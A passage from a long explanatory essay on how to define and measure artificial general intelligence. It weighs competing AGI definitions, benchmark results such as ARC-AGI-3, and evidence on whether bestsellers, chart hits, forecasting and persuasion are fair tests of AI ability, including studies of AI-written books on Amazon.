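Whether the proof is a *revolutionary* breakthrough depends on what the word means. If solving one of the hardest known problems is enough, AI has reached that tier in mathematics, though with a human partner. If a revolution has to change how a field thinks, as relativity did, it may take mathematicians years to find out whether this proof has done so. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of AI reasoning tests, makes a similar distinction. Its organisers say the systems of 2026 can work exhaustively through open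 problems once somebody has stated them formally. They are designing their next test around tasks that require a new idea, which they call the invention gap.

Chen and colleagues never required the superhuman tier for general intelligence, because almost no human would pass it. Passing it strengthens their case but is not necessary for it.

### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* also rejects the full-range standard but reaches a different verdict on current systems. Its 33 authors include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Gary Marcus, who had earlier proposed the much harder five-task test. They compare AI with one well-educated adult and explicitly reject a "superhuman aggregate" of everything educated people collectively know.

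The score is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results by looking for groups of tasks on which people's scores rise and fall together. Ten broad abilities count for 10 percentage points each, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
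| Reading and writing | Write a paragraph on the benefits of exercise | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a two-week trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put three nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a novel draft seen yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
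| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple sums quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided into smaller ones, each worth a set number of points. In long-term memory storage, for example, a system can earn four points for linking pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. There is no official set of questions, so a grader tests each smaller ability with the best tests available at the time and awards the points by hand. Two graders could therefore reach different totals.

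These tasks are very far from the three feats. Writing ability is worth three points, and GPT-4 earned all of them in 2023, so a bestselling novel would not have raised its score. Planning is worth one point, and neither investing nor game design appears on the list. A score of 100 is still harder to reach than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, because it requires mastery of every item. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that a college degree would not guarantee such mastery.

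The paper also acknowledges that the total score can mislead. The equal weights are a choice, and a system could score 90 with a zero for long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. The paper therefore recommends reporting the whole profile of scores. It also warns about "capability contortions", where a strength covers for a weakness. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories can seem to remember a project because its user supplies the whole history each time. This gets expensive and eventually fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

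In August 2026 the definition's website still listed GPT-5's 57% as the highest published score, although much stronger models were in use by then. That figure describes the best systems of 2025 and is probably far too low for those of December 2026.

Much of the disagreement with Chen and colleagues is about memory. People with severe amnesia can still think and talk intelligently. In a comment on Daily Nous, David Duffy likens language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that damages memory, and he does not think such a deficit rules out general intelligence. That seems right if the question is whether something can think, but it is less convincing if the question is whether it can do what an ordinary adult does, because a person with severe amnesia usually needs a lot of help to live and work. Memory also matters a great deal for the three feats, each of which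 takes months or years.

### Whether people are general at all

All of this assumes that people have general intelligence, an assumption Chen and colleagues openly acknowledge. They call the view that nobody has it coherent and interesting, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, considers this assumption the important step and doubts that Turing would have made it.

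In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and three other researchers argue that humans are specialists. Evolution made us good at what survival required, such as walking, seeing and planning. Those things are easy for us and chess is hard, while the reverse is true for computers. In the researchers' view, we feel general only because we cannot perceive our own blind spots.

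Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player of all time. They conclude that he is good only by human standards, and that humans as a species are bad at chess, because programs that play far better than he does are no longer hard to write.

Hassabis and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain is general in the way that a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer) is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that this is far from obvious, and that it wouldn't matter even if it were true, because real people have limited time, memory and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

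The set of all possible problems is a strange test of general intelligence, because most of it consists of patternless tables of inputs and outputs that nobody would want to compute. The tasks people care about have a lot in common, since they involve language, physical objects and other people. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can improve performance. The Carlsen example is more persuasive because people do value chess. It shows that the best human performance is not a natural limit, so it is not an obvious standard to use.

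They also argue against generality mathematically, using the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem. In their version, a system that spreads a fixed amount of energy *E* evenly over *n* tasks has *E*/*n* for each, which approaches zero as *n* grows without limit. This is a good objection to a machine that does literally everything, but a much weaker one to the full-range standard, where the list of tasks is long but finite and the tasks overlap.

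They would therefore drop the concept of AGI. They say a goal for AI research should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that each of the popular definitions fails at least one of these conditions. In their view, *A Definition of AGI* is inconsistent because it takes human cognition as its model of generality. They instead propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns something new. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, so the AI that predicts protein structures should be different from the AI that folds laundry.

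This proposal still demands top achievement. "Any task humans can do" includes writing bestsellers, designing hit games and picking shares, and the system has to learn to do them *better* than people. In that respect it is stricter than the full-range standard. It is looser about timing and form, because a system can learn each skill when someone needs it and specialise as it does so. The proposal is close to the architecture reading of Hassabis's definition, though he and LeCun disagree about whether to call any of this general.

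If Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people are not examples of general intelligence, the argument from ordinary people loses a premise. This does little to help supporters of the full-range standard, because their standard also measures generality by human achievement, a practice Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to give up.

### Disputes over what "intelligence" means

Several philosophers complain that the *Nature* commentary uses shifting definitions of intelligence. In the Daily Nous discussion, Daniel Story points out that it starts with the tasks a human can do, but later calls it an anthropocentric bias to expect a body. The commentary argues that people would ascribe intelligence to an alien that communicated only by radio. Story answers that the alien might well be intelligent, but would lack AGI as the commentary defines it, because it could not do the human tasks that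 involve movement. Another commenter, Will Conner, adds that a brain in a vat might have some kind of intelligence without having *general* intelligence.

Chen and colleagues answer the question of bodies by pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Conner rejects the comparison because Hawking had a body and acted on his own initiative. The words "almost all" in the definition also allow exceptions, which could include movement as well as investing.

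Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, rejects the definition. He imagines an enormous look-up table that stores a suitable answer to everything anyone might type. The table would pass any typed test but have no intelligence, so he concludes that behaviour alone cannot show whether something is intelligent. We credit other people with intelligence partly because we know that they have brains like ours, and nobody knows this about a language model. Chen and colleagues would say that this demands more of machines than of people, but Maudlin says that it is using all the available evidence.

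Maudlin accepts that such a table would be larger than the visible universe, but his point is conceptual and does not depend on its size. His objection applies to the full-range standard as much as to the lower ones, because the table could contain the text of a bestselling novel. Anyone who thinks the table is unintelligent therefore cannot exclude it by asking for harder feats.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects instead that the commentary switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI". It argues that people adopted the term AGI because marketing had stretched "AI" to cover all kinds of machine learning, and they needed a word for something beyond that. People now often use AGI interchangeably with superintelligence, and the term evokes science-fiction robots. A reader who hears that AGI has arrived may therefore believe something much stronger than the commentary shows.

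The post recognises that Chen and colleagues distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence. They could address most of this complaint by dropping the term AGI. The post also describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", which would make the answer to the commentary's title question yes in one sense and no in another. This criticism is harder to address. If it is right, a profile of abilities like the one in *A Definition of AGI* is more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

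### What a person could have learned

The other objection to the argument is that it confuses what people have done with what they are able to do. An accountant who has never written code could probably have become a programmer. We call her generally intelligent partly because of what she could learn, so being unable to program counts less against her than it would against a machine that couldn't learn to. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI in terms of learning, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

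This is a good objection to judging intelligence by a list of accomplishments, but it does not justify the full-range standard. Professional fund managers have learned their trade, yet about 95% of US share funds trail the index over 20 years. The developers of the 97% of Steam games that did not become hits had learned enough to finish and release a game. An ordinary adult could perhaps have learned to do these jobs, but the record gives no reason to think she could have reached the top of one of them, let alone all three. Nobody can test whether the right upbringing would have made the difference.

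The objection does suggest that a better test for machines is to watch them learn something unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, puts a system into small turn-based games, all of which people can solve, without giving it the rules or the goal. The system has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%. It used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Faisal reports that by December the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

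The best systems are therefore about as good as people at learning a small new game, provided the scaffold lets them keep track of their own thinking. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 no points for the closest ability it covers, working out unstated rules from feedback, so at least that score is probably out of date. But mastering a puzzle game is far easier than learning a profession, and the scores do not show what a model would retain months later. The efficiency comparison also counts moves rather than money, and the adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000.

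Chen and colleagues would give all this less weight, because they deny that efficient learning is part of intelligence. Their example is a chess master who took ten years to reach a level that someone else reached in one, though both now play equally well. Their argument holds for chess, but general intelligence includes dealing with situations that nobody has prepared for, where a slow learner is at a disadvantage.

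A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) argues from efficiency that a human with a language model's vast data, memory and energy ought to perform at least as well. The commenter likens comparing the two to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight, and suggests comparing a machine with a human who uses the same energy and space. This is a fair reason to expect more from a machine that has read most of what people have written, and to be less impressed when it passes an exam. But it doesn't show that a generally intelligent system has to equal the best human in every field.

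### General intelligence and equality with the best

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing general intelligence with matching the best humans in every field. An ordinary adult is generally intelligent but does not come close to doing that. Conversely, a set of specialist programs could together match the best humans without any one of them being generally intelligent.

Public announcements tend to blur the difference. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026) replied in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that the model might mark the start of that era but did not prove that AGI had arrived. One of his reasons concerns general intelligence, since he argued that the model had not shown robust human-level intelligence across the full range of real life. Another was that the model had not shown open-ended invention,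 which most generally intelligent people have not shown either.

Each question matters for different purposes. Another commenter on Leiter Reports says someone could reasonably set the bar at the peak of human intelligence, and advises people with brilliant ideas to publish them soon. That bar is the right one for a scientist worried about being overtaken, but the wrong one for deciding whether a machine understands a conversation or can handle an unfamiliar problem.

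*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions the picture of intelligence as a single line, with narrow AI at the bottom, humans in the middle and superintelligence at the top. That picture makes the confusion easy to fall into, because it implies that a machine that has passed the best mathematicians must already have passed the average adult. The published profiles are uneven. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, so a system of its type could do mathematics that few adults could follow and still fail to match a well-educated adult.

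## The case that commercial success is a poor measure of ability

Most people on both sides of the argument over the full-range standard accept that writing a bestseller or beating the market shows ability, but they disagree about whether general intelligence requires that ability. A third view is that these feats are poor measures of ability, because they also depend on chance, on what rivals do and on how the public receives the work. Neither success nor failure at one of them therefore proves whether an AI has general ability. A mathematical proof, by contrast, is right or wrong regardless of who else is working on the problem or whether anyone likes it.

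### Chance and the Music Lab experiment

A publisher can't release the same novel eight times to see how often it becomes a bestseller, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts at Columbia University ran a similar test with songs. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) describes their website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to songs by 48 bands they had never heard of. Most participants came from a website for teenagers.

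Participants picked songs from the list, rated each from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it. The researchers randomly assigned each new arrival either to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs, or to one of eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads and developed separately, which gave eight separate outcomes for the same 48 songs. The independent group's downloads served as the measure of a song's quality, because people in that group couldn't see what others had chosen. Quality here means appeal to this audience, which is what matters for a hit.

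The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made the crowd's choices harder to ignore.

The researchers measured unpredictability as the gap between a song's share of all downloads in two worlds, averaged over every pair of worlds and then over all the songs. If quality alone decided success, the worlds would have differed no more than random halves of the independent group did. They differed more, and the gap grew in the second experiment. The download counts also made success more unequal. In all eight worlds, the popular songs took a larger share of the downloads than in the independent group.

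Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. Measured by market share, the best songs were the least predictable, because a good song could become a huge hit in one world and do only fairly well in another. Salganik and colleagues suggest that this is why experts so often fail to pick hits. Experts may judge quality well, but nobody can know in advance which good song listeners will favor.

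Later experiments support the result. Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the test with 2,930 people whose backgrounds and tastes were quite different, and got similar results. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a study of 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity ranking so that unpopular songs looked like favourites. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although this did not hold for the market as a whole.

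Music Lab was much simpler than the book trade. It had only 48 songs, and participants could visit only once and could not discuss them with each other. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where marketing, reviews and media attention add to it. If so, the same AI-written novel might sell badly in one run of the market and become a bestseller in another.

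### The sales of *The Cuckoo's Calling*

In April 2013 Little, Brown published *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by an unknown writer called Robert Galbraith. According to Hern (2013), in *Sales of "The Cuckoo's Calling" surge by 150,000%*, almost all critics praised it, but few people bought it. In July a newspaper revealed that Galbraith was J. K. Rowling, the author of the Harry Potter books, and sales surged, although neither the text nor its author's ability had changed.

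The Independent reported that British shops sold 43 hardbacks of *The Cuckoo's Calling* in the week before the news that J.K. Rowling had written it, and 17,662 from 14 to 20 July, about 400 times as many. In the United States, the book had sold 504 copies before the news, according to Publishers Weekly's *Stat Shot, 'The Cuckoo's Calling'* (2013), and the publisher then prepared to print 300,000 more. Two weeks later it was the country's top seller, with about 66,000 copies sold in a single week, according to Publishers Weekly's *Galbraith, Rowling Go One, Two on Bestseller List*.

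Early sales were a little higher than those numbers, which leave out other formats. Rowling put the total at 8,500 English-language copies. Publishers Marketplace reported a similar breakdown from the publisher: 1,400 print copies and 800 ebooks in Britain, 2,000 exported copies and 3,800 audio downloads. Spread over three months and several countries, those sales were still far too low to make a bestseller list.

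Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, thought Rowling had more or less run a sociology experiment by accident, according to Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*. But her experiment mostly tested the value of a name. People who bought the book in July had good reason to, since many had enjoyed her earlier ones, and the unmasking was enormous free publicity. Rogers, in *Robert Galbraith Didn't Sell. Why is Anyone Surprised?*, also rejects the idea that the poor early sales were just bad luck, partly because an author who doesn't exist can't help promote the book. An AI author has the same handicap unless a person stands in for it.

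Whichever explanation is right, the novel's sales in the spring of 2013 were a very poor guide to how well Rowling could write. If an AI had written it, people could have cited the 504 copies sold as proof that AI can't write popular fiction.

### Competition between users of the same AI

Suppose an AI model could write thrillers as good as any on sale, and 10,000 people each published one of its novels in the same year. *The New York Times* hardcover fiction list has room for at most 780 novels a year, so at least 9,220 of them would miss it, even if no other novels made the list. More than 90% of the model's users would report that it had failed to produce a bestseller, even though it wrote as well as the best thriller writers.

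A ranking is therefore a poor measure of a technology that everyone can use. The bestseller list has 15 places even if every book on the market improves, whereas more candidates can pass an exam if they all improve. A writer who gets a strong model before her rivals may climb the list, then fall back when they get it too, even though the model has not changed. A fairer test would be whether the model's books could reach the list against human competition alone. Only a company that kept its model private could run this test by publishing.

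Competition can also use up an opportunity. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from summer 2026, describes a founder whose forecasting AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. The founder told the blogger that he couldn't multiply his money by that much again, because his AI had already taken the easy money and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for what was left. Competition works in much the same way in the stock market, where investors use far more money to exploit the same mistakes in prices.

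The argument is weaker for games, since the number of hits on Steam has grown along with the number of releases. Players have limited time and money, so the number of hits can't grow forever, but a hit game doesn't have to push another one off a list of fixed length.

### A country chart that was easy to top

Chance and competition can make a capable author fail. A weak measure of success can also let a product succeed without demonstrating much ability. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated singer, became the first AI-generated song to reach No. 1 on Billboard magazine's Country Digital Song Sales chart. Axios' *America's most-downloaded country artist?* (2025) reported that a second AI act, Cain Walker, was at No. 3. The news alarmed musicians in Nashville because many had been using AI to make demos and had assumed that nobody would sell the results, according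 to Billboard's *Country Update* (2025).

The chart counts only paid downloads, which few people still buy. The human singer Morgan Wallen topped Billboard's more important country chart, which also counts streaming and radio play. The Week's *The most downloaded country song in the US is AI-generated* cites a report in *Time* that a few thousand purchases can be enough to lead the download chart, and that "Walk My Walk" was missing from the daily country charts of Spotify and Apple Music. The Independent's *The most downloaded country song in the US right now* (2025) found that the top song in an October bulletin had sold 3,000 copies. One person could have bought that many for about $3,000, at 99 cents each, though the newspaper did not report that anyone had.

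Breaking Rust had a real audience. Axios reported that it had 2.4 million monthly listeners on Spotify, compared with 1.6 million for Jackson Dean, a human singer whose single was then climbing the country radio charts. The songs are credited to a composer, Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor, whom reporters could not trace, so nobody outside the project knows how much of the work the AI did and how much a person wrote, chose or edited.

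Chart success also reflects a large selection effect. The streaming service Deezer was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or about 18 million a year. Billboard counted at least six AI or AI-assisted acts that entered its charts over a few months. A few chart entries from millions of tracks are weak evidence of how good a typical AI song is, or of whether the makers of "Walk My Walk" could chart again.

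In a week when an AI song topped a Billboard country download chart, Ella Langley's "Choosin' Texas" was No. 2, according to Newser's *An AI Song Is Now Tops on a Billboard Country Chart* (2025). Ten months later, AP's *How Ella Langley's 'Choosin' Texas' became the longest-running No. 1 hit* (2026) called it indisputably the biggest hit of 2026. The download chart had briefly ranked an AI track above a song that became far more popular.

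### How audiences treat AI-made work

Buyers may care who made a work as well as how good it is. Galbraith's novel gained readers when it acquired a famous name, and a song or book may lose them when people learn that a machine made it. According to Deezer, as reported in The Week, a large majority of people want labels on AI-generated music, but people who want labels may still listen. One of Breaking Rust's fans wrote on YouTube, "I can't help what I like", while others seemed not to realise that the singer wasn't human and asked it to tour Australia. These commenters had already chosen the song, so they probably make the public look more tolerant than it is.

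To measure the effect properly, an experimenter would give two random groups the same song, tell only one group that AI had made it, and compare their ratings and the prices they would pay. Any gap would come from the label. A publisher can avoid this kind of penalty by keeping AI's role secret. Sales would then be a better test of the writing, but nobody could publicly credit AI with the success.

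Some people may resist AI art because they believe good art needs an artist who feels something. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 US adults. It defines subjective experience as having one's own point of view, with perceptions such as sights and sounds, and feelings such as pleasure and pain. One question listed 13 tasks and asked which of them an AI would need subjective experience to do at least as well as a skilled human. About 280 researchers and 420 US adults answered for each task.

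| Task | AI researchers who say it requires experience | US adults who say so |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulate vast wealth | 10% | 20% |
| Compose a top 40 song | 13% | 24% |
| Compose evocative music | 27% | 46% |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 16% | 26% |
| Write a complex book | 34% | 56% |
| Make a blockbuster film | 19% | 27% |
| Make a film that resonates | 30% | 51% |

In the survey, 1 means "requires" and 2 means "does not require", so the researchers' average of 1.83 for the bestseller means that most of them thought an AI could write one without feeling anything.

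Both groups set a lower bar for commercial work than for artistic work of the same kind. Many people still apply Geoffrey Jefferson's 1949 demand, that thoughts and emotions should lie behind a sonnet, to a complex book, but far fewer apply it to a bestseller. These answers suggest that if an AI wrote a bestseller, many people would remain unconvinced that it could write a great book. They show only what people believed in 2024, and can't settle whether an artist needs feelings.

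### Whether humans are already near the limit

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that in some fields even the best possible performer might not do much better than a skilled person. They think chess, where AI far outperforms people, is unusual. They expect many other fields to have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because the events themselves are partly random, and they think trained people are already close to that limit. If so, a system could be much more capable than any human and still get about the same results.

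Weather forecasters and others often score predictions by the squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first part is the unavoidable error. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, a perfect forecaster says 70% and can expect a score of 0.21. A fairly good forecaster who says 60% can expect 0.22, which is only 0.01 worse.

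But the "true" probability depends on the forecaster's information. Suppose a system reads far more polls and local news than any person could, and finds that half of these 70% elections are really at 90% and the other half at 50%. The average unavoidable error then falls to 0.17, a bigger improvement than the one from 60% to 70%. The limit therefore holds for a given amount of information, but a machine that can gather more may be able to move it.

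Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is not normal technology*, a response to their essay on the forum LessWrong, describes both predictions as false or soon to be false.

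In the summer of 2026, it was too early to say that AI had matched the best human forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal cup in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In the spring cup, humans came first and second, and a system from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer cup, two humans and two AI systems from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again, but Preseen's system had dropped to 40th, which shows how much luck affects the results of a single tournament.

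Metaculus also scores AI systems and professional forecasters on the same scale. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best AI systems stood at about 31, compared with 36 for the professionals, and were gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, they would draw level around the start of 2027. The estimate is rough because it extends a trend line and adds an allowance for specialised scaffolds that was about nine months old. The blogger judged the best people and the best systems too close to rank, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. In finance, Preseen's system had beaten every human in a dedicated Metaculus contest. Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer cup and a 95% chance that one would win a cup before 2030.

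Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, so a near tie fits their prediction. It would also fit if AI forecasters were still improving and happened to be passing the human level now. If they level off there, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right, but if they keep improving at the same rate, the prediction will look wrong within a year or two. A single AI winning the cup would not refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor expected teams of people to be the hardest to beat.

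Their argument has held up less well for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, that compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

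Whether this contradicts the prediction depends on what counts as acting against one's own interest. Changing your mind about a political issue usually doesn't. Giving to charity costs money, but many donors want to help and are glad they gave. The experiments therefore don't directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerns something closer to talking someone into a bad investment.

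These results do undermine the reason behind Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If unavoidable error already kept human persuaders near the limit, AI could not have beaten the experts so reliably. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute its advantage to how quickly it can produce large amounts of information. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI restricted to human speed and message length. A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could take the tie as a sign that people are close to the limit in judgement. But speed is part of a persuader's ability, and nobody using AI to raise money would slow it down. However, the conversations were all in writing, so a canvasser on a doorstep might do better.

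### What repeated success can show

Supporters of the popular feats have a good reply to the argument from chance, which is that luck can explain one hit but not a long series of them. Their list requires *consistent* success, at least in investing. The Music Lab experiment also supports them, because better songs did better on average, so the luck would mostly cancel out over enough songs.

The strength of the evidence depends on the number of attempts. Suppose 0.5% of a mediocre system's novels become bestsellers, which is about the rate for new US hardcovers, and 5% of a talented system's do. A bestseller from a single attempt is decent evidence of talent, because it is ten times as likely with the talented system. A single flop is almost no evidence, because both systems fail at least 95% of the time.

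Now suppose that the system writes 200 novels and its owner announces only that it has had a bestseller. The mediocre system has a 63% chance of at least one, so the announcement does little to distinguish it from the talented system. The full count is much more useful, because the talented system would average ten bestsellers, while the mediocre one would average one and have only about a 0.4% chance of reaching five.

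This calculation treats each book as an independent trial, but a first bestseller brings readers, reviews and shelf space to the second, so a long run of hits may partly reflect one lucky start. Rowling's pen name suggests a way to avoid this problem. An AI company could publish each novel under a new name, with the same ordinary marketing, and report every title. It would have to spread the books over several years and genres, because novels by the same model might resemble each other and compete for the same readers. A good result would show skill at writing popular novels rather than just luck, but it wouldn't show general ability.

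The same test could count against an AI. If each of its novels had a 5% chance of becoming a bestseller, the chance of publishing 100 without a single bestseller would be only 0.6%. That outcome would be strong evidence that the AI lacked the talent, provided that its publishers had marketed the books normally and that readers had not avoided them because of an AI label.

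## Novels: what AI-written books have achieved

The question of whether AI can write a bestselling novel combines three others: whether AI-written books sell, whether readers like them, and whether they are as good as the best human novels. The answers can differ, since a good cover and a familiar plot can sell a book that most buyers never finish, and a book can be enjoyable but ordinary. The evidence is strongest for sales, which shops record, and weakest for the comparison with the best human novels.

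### Sales on Amazon

The most detailed sales figures come from Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They studied self-published genre fiction ebooks, such as romance, thrillers and fantasy, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They excluded titles that had never ranked better than 1.5 millionth on Amazon, as these had practically no sales. From the rest they drew a random sample of 15,000, balanced by genre and release date, without looking at the text. A large publisher supplied daily sales up to June 2026, and 14,419 of the books had usable data. None of the books had a disclosure about whether it contained AI text.

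The researchers ran the full text of each book through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a passage. Pangram splits a book into short passages and labels each one. A book's score is the share of passages not labeled "Human Written". A score of zero counts as no AI text, a score of up to 25% as light AI text, and anything higher as substantial AI text. A novel in the substantial group could therefore be almost three-quarters human-written.

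| AI text | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Share of the top 5% of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Light | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| Substantial | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

Counting pre-orders and the first 90 days after release, books with no AI text sold on average nearly twice as many copies as books with substantial AI text. That is a clear disadvantage, but much smaller than the term "slop" implies.

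A few of the books with substantial AI text did very well. The most successful sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000, and each of the top 15 brought in at least $220,000. Eight books under one author name made $1.7 million in total. These sums are before Amazon's share. The top book averaged about 1,500 copies a week, within the very rough range that once put a hardcover novel on the *New York Times* list, although ebook sales don't count towards a hardcover ranking.

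By the end of the period, 31% of new entrants to the top 25 had substantial AI text, up from almost none in early 2023. Chakrabarty and colleagues compiled this top 25 separately for each of eight genres and each quarter, ranking only the books in their sample by Amazon sales rank. Science fiction made up about 3% of the sample, or roughly 450 books over three years, so a fairly ordinary seller could make the top 25 there. Amazon's and newspapers' own bestseller charts also include books from the big publishers and the self-published books that the sample missed.

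### How far to trust the detector

According to its documentation, the version of Pangram used in the study wrongly flags 0.04% of human texts and misses 0.14% of AI texts. If the first rate held for these books and people had written all 14,419, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about six. It put 2,880 in the substantial group, so false positives cannot explain the overall result.

The light group is less reliable because a single flagged passage is enough to put a book in it. If a novel has 300 passages and each has a 0.04% chance of being wrongly flagged, about 11% of entirely human-written novels would end up in this group.

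AI text that detectors miss is a bigger problem. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of readers' suspicions in Amazon reviews, warns that detector accuracy varies sharply with how people produced the text. An earlier version of Pangram caught 97% of passages from ordinary chatbots, but only 3% of those from a model given extra training on one author's books. The study of Amazon sales may therefore count some of the most skilful AI writing as human, which would make AI books look less successful than they are.

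*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, a larger study by the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), found AI text in more than half of the books released on Amazon in 2025. It too found lower average quality in these books, judging by how much people used them. According to NBER's summary, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, they sampled over 333,000 releases, and monthly releases had roughly tripled since 2022, to about 300,000. They probably found a higher share of AI books than Chakrabarty and colleagues partly because they did not first remove the books that hardly anyone bought.

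### The effect on human authors

The number of competing books may matter more than their quality to authors who don't use AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared books released in 2023 with books released in 2025 over the same launch period. Among books with no AI text that sold at least one copy, revenue per book fell in seven of the eight genres. It rose by 35% in fantasy and horror, the genre where AI text arrived latest and spread least.

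Human authors also lost places in the top 25. Books with no AI text held about 88% of those places in the genres and months with the fewest AI books, but about 63% where AI books were most common. Part of this difference is due to the number of AI books released, which would win them more places even if they were no better than before.

The researchers call this dilution and acknowledge that they have only observed it, not tested its cause in an experiment. They argue that the fantasy exception counts against a general slump in the market, and it does, but a change in taste towards fantasy would produce the same pattern. Revenue per book also isn't the same as an author's income, because an author can publish more books or fewer.

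Readers may have gained from AI books even as authors lost. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by 7% in 2025. Most AI books were poor, but there were so many that the number of reasonably good books rose.

### Coral Hart's 370 novels

The sales study can't show how any of its authors worked, but Coral Hart, a South African romance writer who uses a pseudonym, has described her method publicly. She published more than 370 books in 20 months, according to The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026). She writes the concept, characters and outline. AI then drafts and edits the text, and a human proofreader checks it for errors and "AI tells".

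Wilkins (2026), in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*, reports that Hart had already been in publishing for about 14 years and had written a few dozen romances without AI. Hart considers ChatGPT very good at dialogue but terrible at prose, and she uses xAI's Grok for sex scenes. She says she can now draft an entire book in one sequence. AI does most of the writing, but Hart decides what each book is about and how it should appeal to romance readers.

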